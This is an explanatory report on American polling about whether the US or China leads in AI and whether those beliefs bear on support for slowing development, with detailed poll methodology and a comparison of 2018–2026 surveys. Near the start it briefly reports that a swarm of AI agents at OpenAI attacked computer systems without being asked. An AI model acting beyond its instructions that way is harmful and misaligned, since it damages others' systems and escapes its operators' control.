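# What Americans believe about who leads the US–China AI race, and whether it affects support for slower development

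## Three beliefs about the AI race and how polls measure them

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians often describe them as running a race. Pollsters ask Americans which country is ahead, how much it matters that the United States comes first, and how much they fear what China could do with AI. The answers bear on the policy dispute over whether the United States should develop AI more slowly to make it safer.

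The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would carry on. If American companies had to test their systems for longer or wait for permission to release them, the argument goes, Chinese companies would overtake them, and the world would get the same dangerous technology anyway. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", argued along these lines after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He said President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. President Donald Trump made a similar argument in May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the draft. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

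Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, writes that Senator Ted Cruz, like Trump and Sacks, has argued that regulation puts the American lead at risk. Cruz chaired a 2025 Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The argument predates the current models. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, and that opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

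In September 2026, by contrast, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which urged the industry to slow, but not halt, the improvement of its models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed the same day, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports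 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips in question, called the risks overblown.

Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Within days Trump was calling the warnings a hoax and, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026), a conspiracy to China's benefit. At the end of the month he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according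 to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House took steps toward a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

Critics of this position reply that racing itself adds to the danger. A government afraid of coming second has a reason to cut back on testing and oversight, its rival then has the same reason, and safety practice gets worse on both sides. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three risks: the United States could lose the race; fear that the balance of power was shifting could start a war, particularly if each side misjudged the other's strength; or both countries could lose control of systems far more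 intelligent than people. They also question the premise, since China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that giving up safety rules for the sake of the race makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow development a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that leads don't last because AI capabilities spread within months, that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that systems built without safeguards give adversaries tools for propaganda and biological weapons.

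The point about speed is the least useful of these in the present dispute, because a rule meant only to slow AI development cannot be defended by saying that it won't slow it. Amodei concedes the loss of speed. In a passage that appears in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage".

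### What the argument needs from public opinion

People who argue that a slower United States would lose to China usually also claim that Americans who think China is ahead, or who find it dangerous, will refuse to support slower and safer AI development. Polls can test the second claim but not the first. The second claim combines several beliefs that a respondent may or may not hold, so this section gives each one a fixed name.

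*Perceived lead* is a respondent's belief about which country is ahead in AI. *Importance of leading* is how much a respondent says it matters that the United States is first. *Perceived threat* is how much a respondent fears what China, its government or its companies could do with AI. The political claim is meant to predict *willingness to slow*, which is support for rules or pauses that make AI development slower in exchange for safety. A respondent can hold the three beliefs in any combination. For example, someone may think the United States is far ahead and still fear Chinese AI.

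The claim holds only if each of the three beliefs makes people less likely to support slower AI development, and it is not obvious that any of them does.

Perceived lead is the oddest case, because officials with different views of who is ahead have all concluded that the United States should hurry. Sacks reasoned from a close race, saying DeepSeek's model showed that it was "very competitive", while Trump reasoned from a race that the United States is winning. If being level and being ahead are both reasons to hurry, then the belief about who leads has very little effect on the conclusion. An ordinary respondent could also reason the other way, thinking that a comfortable lead leaves time for testing, or that an agreement with China might be more attractive than trying to regain a lost lead.

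The belief that leading is important seems more likely to support the claim, since people who don't care about being first have no reason to give anything up for it. But the argument also requires them to believe that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, and to value the lead more than the safety those rules would bring. A question about importance alone doesn't show which they would give up, because respondents can call both leading and safety "very important" without contradicting themselves.

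People who see Chinese AI as a threat can support very different policies. They may want the US to outbuild China, or they may want to deny China advanced chips, which slows Chinese developers without restricting American ones. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic's head of public policy called for denying China chips, along with mandatory testing in the US, on the day Amodei's essay was published. Fear of Chinese AI may also be part of a wider fear of AI, whoever builds it. In that case, the people most worried about China could be among those most in favor of slowing all AI development.

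Amodei shows that the combination is at least coherent. He writes as though the United States is ahead, and in a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He would score high on importance of leading and on perceived threat, yet he wants to slow down. Trump agrees with him about who is ahead and how much that matters, but draws the opposite conclusion. Finding out how common each view is among the public requires a particular kind of survey data.

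### Reading the polls

News stories usually report a poll's *topline*, the share of all respondents who gave each answer to a question. A reader can't tell from separate toplines for perceived lead and willingness to slow development whether the same people gave both answers. That requires a *crosstab*, a table that splits the answers to one question by group or by the answers to another question. Most published crosstabs split by party, age, sex and education. The most important one here compares willingness to slow development among people who think China is ahead and people who think the United States is. Pollsters publish it much less often, so a reader may have to ask them for it.

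When reading crosstabs, it is easy to confuse the share who want slower development among people who think China is ahead with the share who think China is ahead among people who want slower development. The political claim is about the first. Even a strong pattern there would not show whether one belief causes the other, since party loyalty, for instance, could shape both.

Poll results depend partly on how the pollster found the respondents. A *probability panel* is a standing survey group that people cannot volunteer for. Its members are recruited by random selection from the whole population, commonly by drawing home addresses from a near-complete list and mailing invitations. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up themselves, often through an advertisement and for a small reward. Opt-in surveys are cheap and fast, but the people who join may differ from those who don't, and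 some click through the questions carelessly to collect the payment. In polls about AI, people who spend enough time online to join a panel may also know more about the technology and use it more than most people do.

Pollsters correct for part of this by *weighting*, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the population. If people under 30 make up 20 percent of adults but only 10 percent of the sample, each of them counts double. Probability panels need weighting too, because some groups answer less often than others. Weighting can correct imbalances only in the traits the pollster includes, such as age, education or past vote. If the young people who answered are unusually keen on technology, weighting by age won't correct for that and will give their views more influence on the result.

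The *margin of error* is the range of chance variation to expect in a result because the pollster asked only a sample. Take a simple random sample of 2,702 people, which is the number of registered voters in the survey that Swartz describes, and suppose that half of them give a certain answer. At the conventional 95 percent level the margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,702) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points either way. The true figure would then plausibly lie between about 48 and 52 percent. (More exactly, if pollsters repeated the survey many times and drew such a range around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure.)

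That number is a best case for several reasons. It applies to the whole sample, and the margin is larger for subgroups. Among 900 Republicans in the same survey, it would be 3.3 points. It also applies to a single percentage, whereas a claim about who is ahead usually rests on the gap between two. If, hypothetically, 40 percent named one country and 36 percent the other, the 4-point gap would have its own margin of about 3.3 points, so a headline saying that more Americans pick the first country would be barely defensible. Weighting adds further uncertainty, since a few heavily weighted people can move the result. No margin of error includes the error from a badly worded question, and the formula assumes random selection. Opt-in pollsters often publish a margin of error too, but theirs depends on the assumption that weighting has removed the differences between volunteers and everyone else,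 which the formula does not test.

A question's wording includes its answer options. Many people have never considered which country leads in AI, and a *"not sure" option* lets them say so. Without it, some will skip the question and others will guess, and the guesses will look like opinions. Suppose 42 percent pick the United States, 28 percent pick China and 30 percent are not sure (again, invented figures). A writer who drops the unsure respondents can report the same data as 60 to 40 for the United States, even though only 42 percent of the people surveyed picked it. Two polls on the same subject are comparable only if they treat unsure respondents the same way.

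Finally, polls differ in the population they survey. Swartz's figures describe registered voters. The Associated Press-NORC survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) sampled US adults, a larger group that includes noncitizens and the many unregistered citizens, who tend to be younger. Registered voters are the better population for claims about elections, and adults are better for claims about "Americans". If a poll of adults one year and a poll of registered voters the next give different results, part of the difference may come from the change in population rather than a change in opinion.

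## Asking who is ahead: why two 2026 polls disagree

Two polls from the summer of 2026 gave opposite results on which country Americans think is ahead in AI. On June 15 Politico reported on a survey by the British research firm Public First in which twice as many Americans put the United States ahead as put China ahead. On July 23 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, published a survey in which three times as many Americans put China ahead as put the United States ahead. Writers can currently support either claim about what Americans believe by citing only one of the polls.

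### How each pollster asked

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from its American Trends Panel, a probability panel, online or by telephone between June 22 and 28. According to Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 12 percent said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent said China was, 18 percent said the two were about equally advanced, and 33 percent were not sure. Refusals and blanks rounded to 0 percent, according to Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

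In the questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2026) released with the results, the question began "Overall, when it comes to developing artificial intelligence (AI), do you think..." Respondents could choose "The U.S. is more advanced than China", the reverse, an answer that the two countries were "about equally advanced", or "Not sure", which appeared below a blank line.

The Public First survey was much bigger, but its more than 18,000 respondents were spread across 15 countries, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*, the Politico report (Dahlkamp, 2026). The report says just over half of the Americans saw the United States as dominant. *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* (Wilkins) gives the American split as 51 percent for the United States, 24 percent for "China is leading", and 25 percent for "don't know". *China's AI outpaces global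 rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) gives the same figures for the two countries and says the question was about "AI capability and innovation".

Neither Wilkins nor Chen gives the full question, the interview dates or the number of Americans who answered. Anyone relying on the 51 percent should first get Public First's tables. The firm's earlier surveys give a rough idea of the sample size. Public First (2023) surveyed 2,052 American adults online in March 2023, and Murphy (2024), in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US*, describes a survey of 1,007 in May 2024. If the firm divided its 18,000 interviews in 2026 evenly among the 15 countries, about 1,200 were with Americans.

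### How far apart the results are

About half of Pew's respondents named neither country, compared with a quarter of Public First's, so it is fairer to compare only the people who named one. In Pew's poll, 12 percent of respondents chose the United States and 36 percent chose China, so the United States' share among those who named a country was 12 ÷ 48 = 25 percent. In Public First's, 51 percent chose the United States and 24 percent chose China, which makes its share 51 ÷ 75 = 68 percent, or 43 percentage points higher.

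Chance cannot produce a difference that large. Pew's margin of error for the whole sample is 1.8 points, according to Sputnik's *皮尤调查：更多美国人认为中国领导世界AI发展* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. (A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.7 points, and weighting accounts for the rest.) About 1,670 of Pew's respondents named a country, which gives the 25 percent a margin of roughly 2.2 points. Suppose that Public First interviewed only 1,000 Americans, of whom 750 named a country. The margin on the 68 percent would then be about 3.3 points. The margin on a difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

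√(2.2² + 3.3²) ≈ 4 points.

The difference is more than ten times that. Even if Public First had interviewed only 200 Americans, the margin would rise to just 8 points, so the missing sample size doesn't affect the conclusion.

Americans probably didn't change their minds between the two polls either. Public First had finished interviewing by June 15 and Pew started on June 22, though the gap may have been longer than a week because Public First's interviews could date from well before Politico's report. A reversal this large within weeks, or even a few months, would be extraordinary, even though people who have rarely thought about a subject can change their answers quickly. The difference more probably comes from how the pollsters asked or whom they asked.

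### What the answer options can explain

The clearest difference in design is whether the polls offered "about equally advanced" as an answer. The American figures that Wilkins reports from Public First add up to 100 percent without that answer, so the firm apparently did not offer it. If so, people who think the countries are level had to pick one of them or say they didn't know.

The table shows how much this could matter by starting from Pew's result and reassigning respondents from the "equal" and "not sure" groups under different assumptions. The third and fourth rows are deliberately extreme because they count everyone reassigned as saying the United States is ahead.

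| Assumption | US ahead | China ahead | US share of those naming a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's published result | 12% | 36% | 25% |
| The "equal" group splits one to three, like those who named a country | 16.5% | 49.5% | 25% |
| The whole "equal" group picks the US | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| The same, and 8 points of the "not sure" group also pick the US | 38% | 36% | 51% |
| Public First's reported result | 51% | 24% | 68% |

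The 8 points in the fourth row are the difference between Pew's 33 percent "not sure" and Public First's 25 percent "don't know". Even when every assumption favors the United States, the result is 17 points below Public First's.

The figures for China are even harder to explain this way. When a pollster removes an answer, the people who would have chosen it have to choose something else, but everyone else has no obvious reason to change their answer. China's 36 percent should therefore have stayed the same or grown in a poll without the "equal" answer, but in Public First's poll it was 24 percent, a third lower.

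A less visible "don't know" option would have had the same effect, leading some unsure people to pick each country without drawing anyone away from China. Public First probably did show respondents the option, since a quarter of the Americans chose it. The answer options very likely explain why so many more people named a country in Public First's poll, but not why the two countries switched order.

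The order of the answers matters less, at least in the Pew Research Center poll. Pew showed some respondents the United States first and others China first, and kept "equal" and "not sure" at the end for everyone, so any advantage from being listed first cancels out in the total. Pew also recorded in its data file which order each person saw, so an analyst can measure that advantage by comparing the two groups.

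It is unclear from the coverage whether Public First rotated the order of its answers. If the United States always came first, some hurried respondents will have chosen it for that reason. But about 44 percent of all respondents would have had to click the first answer, whatever it was, to raise the share choosing the United States from Pew's 12 percent to 51 percent. Careless answering on that scale would make the whole survey unreliable. An effect of a few points is plausible and would add to any other causes of the gap.

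### "More advanced" and "leading"

Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, while Public First apparently asked which one was leading. Respondents may have understood these questions differently. Asked who is leading, they may think of the best-known products and the richest companies, most of which are American, whereas a question about who is more advanced in *developing* AI may make them think of how fast each country is progressing, or of factories and robots, and remember news stories about China. Pew itself treats the two wordings as equivalent. The title of its chart says more Americans see China as "the leader in developing AI", although the question did not use the word "leader".

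"Leading" is also the word politicians use. Dahlkamp recounts that Trump said "We are leading China by a lot" a few days before the Politico report. A respondent with no firm opinion might recognize the phrase and repeat it.

All of this is conjecture, because neither pollster is known to have tried both wordings on the same population. The wording that Public First's respondents saw is also uncertain. Dahlkamp writes of the "dominant AI superpower", Wilkins of "dominating the AI race", and Chen of capability and innovation, so some of these phrases must be the journalists' own.

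The results from the other countries rule out one version of the explanation, that Public First's question steered everybody toward the United States. People in 11 of the 15 countries put China first. In Canada, by Wilkins's figures, 27 percent chose the United States and 40 percent chose China. The split was 26 to 44 in Britain and 36 to 49 in Mexico. Among people who named one of the two, the share choosing the United States was therefore 40 percent in Canada, 37 percent in Britain and 42 percent in Mexico, compared with 68 percent among Americans.

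Americans may have answered partly out of loyalty, but this can explain the disagreement only if "leading" triggers loyalty much more strongly than "more advanced" does. Pew's respondents were also Americans comparing their country with a rival. A question about who leads can sound like a question about national standing, and people may be reluctant to rank their own country second. When Public First asked about trust, respondents similarly put models from their own country first, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

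The coverage of Public First's poll also contains mistakes. The Next Web writes that a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries put China ahead, but the Canadian and British figures contradict this. Wilkins writes that nearly half of Americans were "down on their own country's AI capabilities", but that group includes the 25 percent who said they didn't know who leads, which doesn't imply a low opinion of the United States.

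### Who answered, and what they had just been asked

The two pollsters may also have used different types of panel. The tables from Public First's 2023 survey list the method only as "Online Survey", which commonly means an opt-in panel, and its 2026 survey may well have used the same method. If so, the two 2026 samples could differ even after weighting.

However, no mix of the groups that Pew reported separately, whether by sex, party or use of AI chatbots, could produce a figure near 51 percent. No more than 18 percent of any of these groups said the United States was ahead. Among chatbot users, for instance, the figure was 16 percent.

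Party balance probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because it would shift the result in the wrong direction. Public First weighted its American samples in 2023 and 2024 by age, gender, race or ethnicity, education and geography, but not by party or past vote. The weighted 2023 sample had 854 Democrats and 592 Republicans. Pew found Democrats less likely than Republicans to put the United States ahead, so a similar surplus of Democrats in the 2026 sample would have lowered the share of respondents who put the United States ahead.

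Random clicking, another familiar problem with opt-in panels, also doesn't explain why one country got twice the support of the other. People who answer at random spread evenly across the options, which pulls the results closer together.

The remaining possibility is that the two polls' respondents differed in traits that nobody measured. People who volunteer for online surveys might follow American technology companies more closely, or might be more willing to name a country when unsure. One earlier result weakly suggests that something about the firm's respondents matters. In 2023 Public First let Americans pick up to three countries that "are leaders in AI research", and 45 percent picked the United States against 38 percent for China. The firm has therefore found the United States ahead twice, with two different questions. But respondents in 2023 could name both countries, and three years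 of news separate the surveys, so the pattern could easily have other causes.

Earlier questions in a survey can also affect later answers by bringing certain facts to mind. Just before asking who is more advanced, Pew Research Center asked whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, which seems unlikely to have steered respondents toward China. The question about the importance of leading came afterwards, so it could not have influenced the answers. However, Pew held back the earlier part of the questionnaire for future release, and the survey was titled "Global AI". If that part included questions about Chinese AI, respondents may already have had China in mind.

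Public First's survey covered more topics. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that it asked about people's worries about AI, including job losses and a loss of human control. It also asked which countries' models people trusted and where their data should be kept. The Next Web reports that most people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the survey must also have asked which products people used. If that question came before the one about who leads, respondents had just been thinking about American products. This could help explain why the two polls disagree, but the order of the questions and the size of any effect are unknown.

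Only the missing "equal" answer has direct support as an explanation, and it accounts for at most part of the disagreement. The different wording seems the most plausible explanation for the rest, since it could change which country people choose, followed by differences between the panels. There isn't enough evidence for either to conclude that it explains why the polls disagree.

### A poll that named no rival

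Gallup asked a related question in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that works on technological competition. Gallup drew the respondents from its own panel, also a probability panel, and asked them whether the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI development, keeping pace with them or falling behind. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 12 percent chose moving ahead, 34 percent keeping pace and 22 percent falling behind, while 32 percent were unsure.

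As in Pew's poll, 12 percent put the United States ahead and about a third were unsure. But the two questions measure different things, so the similar figures don't confirm each other. "Moving ahead" and "falling behind" describe a direction, while Pew asked which country is more advanced. A person who thinks the United States has a large but shrinking lead could reasonably answer that it is falling behind, but would tell Pew that it is more advanced than China.

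The polls also use different comparison groups. Gallup's "other countries" includes China, but also many countries with hardly any AI industry. Some respondents will have had China in mind and others a rough world average, and the results do not separate them. This may be one reason why 34 percent chose "keeping pace" in Gallup's poll, while only 18 percent chose "about equally advanced" in Pew's. The Gallup result therefore does not measure how Americans see the race with China.

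Gallup's poll makes it less likely that Pew drew an unusual sample. Among Gallup respondents who chose one of the two outer answers, 35 percent (12 ÷ 34) chose the one favorable to the United States, which is closer to Pew's 25 percent than to Public First's 68 percent. But Gallup's poll can't show why Pew and Public First disagree, because it resembles Pew's in almost every respect that might matter. Both used a probability panel, offered a middle answer, and asked about the development of AI, and any of these could explain why they found so few people who put the United States ahead.

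### A test that would settle it

Pollsters can find out with a *split-ballot test*, which gives random groups within one sample different wordings of the same question. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers beyond the margin of error can be attributed to the wording.

The question's wording and its "about equal" option both need testing, which requires four versions. Half of the respondents would see "more advanced in developing AI" and half would see "leading in AI". Within each group, half would have "about equal" as a possible answer. Every version would include the same "not sure" option, and the pollster would rotate the order of the two countries.

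With 4,000 respondents, each version goes to 1,000 people, but the main comparisons are more precise than that suggests. To measure the effect of "leading", the pollster compares all 2,000 people who saw that word with the 2,000 who did not. The margin on the difference is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 2,000 + 0.25 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points, and slightly more after weighting. An effect large enough to explain much of a 43-point disagreement would be unmistakable. The pollster could also test the effect of earlier questions at no cost in precision, by asking a random half of each group which AI products they use before asking who is ahead.

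To test the panels, the pollster would run the same four versions in the same week on a probability panel and an opt-in panel. If the share choosing the United States jumps whenever respondents see "leading", by about the same amount in both panels, the wording is the main cause. If each panel instead gives much the same result for all four versions, but the opt-in panel always favors the United States more, the cause is who answered. Nobody can randomly assign people to be survey volunteers, so this comparison would not reveal what makes volunteers different, but readers would still learn how far to trust opt-in polls on this question.

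Until someone runs such a test, a new survey can at least avoid the ambiguities that these polls have exposed. A suitable question would be:

> Thinking about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exist today, which comes closest to your view?
>
> The U.S. is ahead of China / China is ahead of the U.S. / The two are about even / Not sure

"Most capable systems" specifies the comparison, so respondents do not have to choose among research, sales, robots and number of users. "Today" limits the question to the present position, excluding the direction of change that Gallup's question measured. Naming China makes clear which country is the rival. The pollster should rotate the first two answers, as Pew did, and put the question before any others about China or particular AI products. This wording is also untested, and would be a sensible third version to include in the split-ballot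 test. A pollster who wants to track change since June 2026 should instead repeat Pew's question word for word.

A follow-up question would make the results easier to compare with polls that have no middle answer. It would ask people who say "about even" or "not sure" which country they would pick if they had to. The pollster should publish the answers to the two questions separately, because people who name a country only when pressed hold a much weaker opinion than people who name one right away.

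## Comparing answers from 2018 to 2026

The Pew and Public First polls of 2026 got different results, and two polls taken eight years apart could differ by as much without anyone changing their mind. To show that opinion has changed, a pollster has to ask the same question with the same answer options, and reach the same population in the same way. Ideally, the questions that come before it in the survey also stay the same.

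Very few questions about the AI race meet that standard. Most of the well-known figures come from pollsters who asked their question only once. The best repeated series comes from the Ronald Reagan Institute, a conservative think tank, which has asked people to compare American and Chinese AI directly only since November 2023.

### Two surveys from 2018

The most careful early evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a University of Oxford study. The survey firm YouGov interviewed 2,000 adults between June 6 and 14, 2018, and weighted the answers to represent all American adults. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

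Researchers randomly assigned half the respondents to rate how good the United States was at AI research and development "compared with other industrialized countries", and the other half to rate China. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 10 percent of those rating the United States called its AI research the best in the world, and another 36 percent called it "above average". For China, the figures were 7 percent and 45 percent.

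In 2018, more respondents gave the top rating to the United States than to China, but more gave China one of the top two ratings, by 52 to 46 percent. Each group had about 1,000 people, so the margin of error on that 6-point gap is roughly 4.4 points, and the lean toward China is probably not due to chance. Most Americans did not see their country as clearly superior at the time, more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

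The figures can't show how many people thought China was ahead, because each respondent rated only one country, as the Center for the Governance of AI acknowledges. Someone who rated China "above average" might have rated the United States "best in the world" if asked. Comparing the 52 percent with the 36 percent who called China more advanced in Pew's 2026 poll therefore doesn't show that China's reputation fell. However, people who see only one country have less reason to defend their own against a rival, which is an advantage over a direct comparison.

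The low share for "best in the world" may also have little to do with AI, because Americans seem to use that rating sparingly. In an earlier survey cited in the same chapter, only 15 percent of the public called American scientific achievements in general the best in the world, compared with 45 percent of scientists.

A month before Zhang and Dafoe's survey, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, did ask people to choose a leader. Darrell West, who oversaw the work, used Google Surveys to question 1,535 adult internet users from May 9 to 11, 2018. Brookings published these results:

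| Answer | Leading country in AI in 2018 | Leading country in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 21% |
| Japan | 19% | 14% |
| China | 15% | 20% |
| South Korea | 4% | 3% |
| Russia | 4% | 4% |
| Europe | 2% | 3% |
| Don't know or no answer | 35% | 35% |

When respondents looked ahead ten years, China's share rose 5 points, Japan's fell 5 points, and the American share stayed the same. Slightly more people still expected the United States to lead than China, 21% to 20%. The title of the Brookings article nevertheless says Americans were concerned that the United States would fall behind China, though West did not ask whether they were concerned. Zhang and Dafoe describe the same poll as finding that Americans expected China to draw level within ten years. This isn't quite right either, because respondents were split over who would lead and could not choose a tie.

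"Artificial intelligence" meant something different to many people in 2018. Some of the 19 percent who named Japan may have been thinking of robots or consumer electronics. If someone repeated the Brookings questions word for word today, part of any change in the answers would come from what people now picture when they hear the term.

### DeepSeek without a baseline

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 was the event most likely to change Americans' minds about who leads. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, the company's claims to have matched or overtaken its rivals for only $6 million sent stock markets down around the world, and its chat program became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores.

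The polling firm TIPP surveyed 1,478 adults online between January 29 and 31 for the February poll it runs with the opinion website Issues & Insights. According to the website's report, *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?*, 60 percent were very or somewhat concerned about China "potentially surpassing the U.S." in AI development, and 28 percent were not. Republicans were the most concerned, at 68 percent, followed by Democrats at 58 and independents at 55. A smaller majority, 54 percent, wanted the government to invest more in AI to stay competitive with China.

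According to the headline, a majority fear losing the American lead, but TIPP never asked respondents whether they thought the United States was ahead. People who thought China had already overtaken the United States had no obvious way to say so. They might have answered "very concerned", or "not at all concerned" because it was too late, and their answers would look the same as those of people who thought the United States was far ahead.

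Issues & Insights reports no earlier result for the question, so the 60 percent can't show that DeepSeek made anyone more worried. The closest earlier result is from the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2023), where 79 percent were concerned about the United States falling behind China technologically. That figure is probably higher because the Reagan Institute's pollsters had first told people about a Chinese government policy of achieving supremacy in AI by 2030, rather than because concern fell by 19 points after DeepSeek.

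A small change in wording makes the 2021 and 2023 answers to that question hard to compare. The introduction in February 2021 said that China might achieve superiority "as soon as 2022", and the pollsters dropped that line in 2023. In both surveys 79 percent were concerned, but the share who were *extremely* concerned fell from 48 to 41 percent. It is impossible to tell whether people had become calmer or were responding to a less alarming introduction.

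### The one series that spans the release

The Reagan Institute commissioned eight national defense surveys between 2018 and 2025. Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, conduct them jointly (Reagan Institute, *National Defense Survey*, 2025). The surveys combine telephone interviews with an online panel. The 2023 sample included 945 people by telephone and 1,561 online (Reagan Institute, *2023 National Defense Survey*, 2023).

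Since 2023 the pollsters have asked whether the United States has superiority over China, the two are about equal, or China has superiority, in ten areas that include AI. The timing of the last two readings is useful. The 2024 interviews took place just after that November's presidential election, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), about two months before R1 came out. The next round ran from October 23 to November 3, 2025, about nine months after. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) gives the results for AI:

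| Answer | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US has superiority | 26% | 34% | 30% |
| About equal | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| China has superiority | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Don't know | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| US share of those naming a country | 47% | 58% | 51% |

Between the readings on either side of DeepSeek's release, the American lead shrank from 9 points to 1. The pollsters put the AI question to half of the sample in 2025, about 1,250 people. If they did the same in 2024, the gap between the two countries has a margin of about 4.2 points in each year, and the margin on the change is

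√(4.2² + 4.2²) ≈ 6 points.

An 8-point change is outside that margin, but not by much. The published percentages are rounded, so the true change could be as small as 6 points, and weighting widens the margin a little.

A general loss of confidence in the country would have lowered the American figure in the other nine areas too. Instead, between 2024 and 2025 it rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in two, and none of the falls was as large as the 4 points for AI. China's 4-point gain in AI was also its biggest in any area. This makes it more likely that something specific to AI changed. DeepSeek is an obvious candidate, but the readings are a full year apart, so its effect can't be separated from that of everything else that happened in AI in 2025.

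Earlier questions in the 2025 survey may also have contributed. The respondents who compared the two countries on AI had already answered questions about keeping advanced AI chips from China, stopping its military from developing AI, and American reliance on Chinese rare earth minerals. The Reagan Institute lists no earlier results for these questions, so they were probably new that year. They came dozens of questions before the comparison, which should have weakened any effect, but even a small effect could produce a 4-point change.

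The increase between 2023 and 2024 is larger and harder to explain. The United States went from 3 points behind China to 9 points ahead, a 12-point change with a margin of error of about 7 points. (The 2023 figure is less precise because only about a quarter of the sample answered the AI question.) The American figure rose in all ten areas that year, by 8 points for AI and by an average of almost 4 points for the others. The share who thought the country was heading in the right direction also rose, from 25 to 37 percent. About half of the rise for AI may therefore reflect a better general mood.

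From 2023 to 2025, the American figure rose by 4 points, which could be due to chance, and the Chinese figure did not change. The clearest change was in the share answering "don't know", which fell by almost half.

Another question in the same surveys, which goes back further, asks whether the United States is the best in the world, one of the best or not one of the best at developing and producing AI. The share answering "best in the world" was 17 percent in February 2021, 16 percent in November 2023, and 24 percent in both November 2024 and November 2025. The share was nearly unchanged a year after the late-2022 release of ChatGPT, an American success that made AI a household subject, and it also showed no change after DeepSeek's release. It rose only between 2023 and 2024, when the share giving that answer about satellites and rockets also rose, from 28 to 34 percent.

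The share of respondents choosing "best in the world" was 10 percent in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey and 24 percent in the Reagan Institute's, but these figures also don't form a trend, because the questions differed. Zhang and Dafoe offered "above average" as the next answer down, while the Reagan Institute offered "one of the best" and introduced AI as a technology important for national security.

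Extending the direct comparison into 2026 with other pollsters' results is even riskier. The Reagan Institute put belief in American superiority at 30 percent in November 2025. Adding Pew's result from the following June would make it appear to have fallen to 12 percent, while adding Public First's would make it appear to have risen to 51 percent.

The next source to read is the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted in the days after the November midterm elections. The institute's overview does not mention AI, but it describes a "dour mood" in which ratings of every American ally fell. If the AI figures also fell, the first step is to check in the toplines whether they fell further than those for ships, aircraft and the economy.

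### A comparison with the space race

Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) compares two Gallup results from sixty years apart. In Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), 15 percent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. In 1965, nearly half thought the United States was ahead of Russia in space.

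The modern figure is a forecast, while the 1965 figure is a judgment about the present. People can think their country is ahead today and still doubt that it will be in ten years, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. The forecast also requires the United States to beat every other country, while the 1965 figure concerns a single rival. Both differences lower the modern figure.

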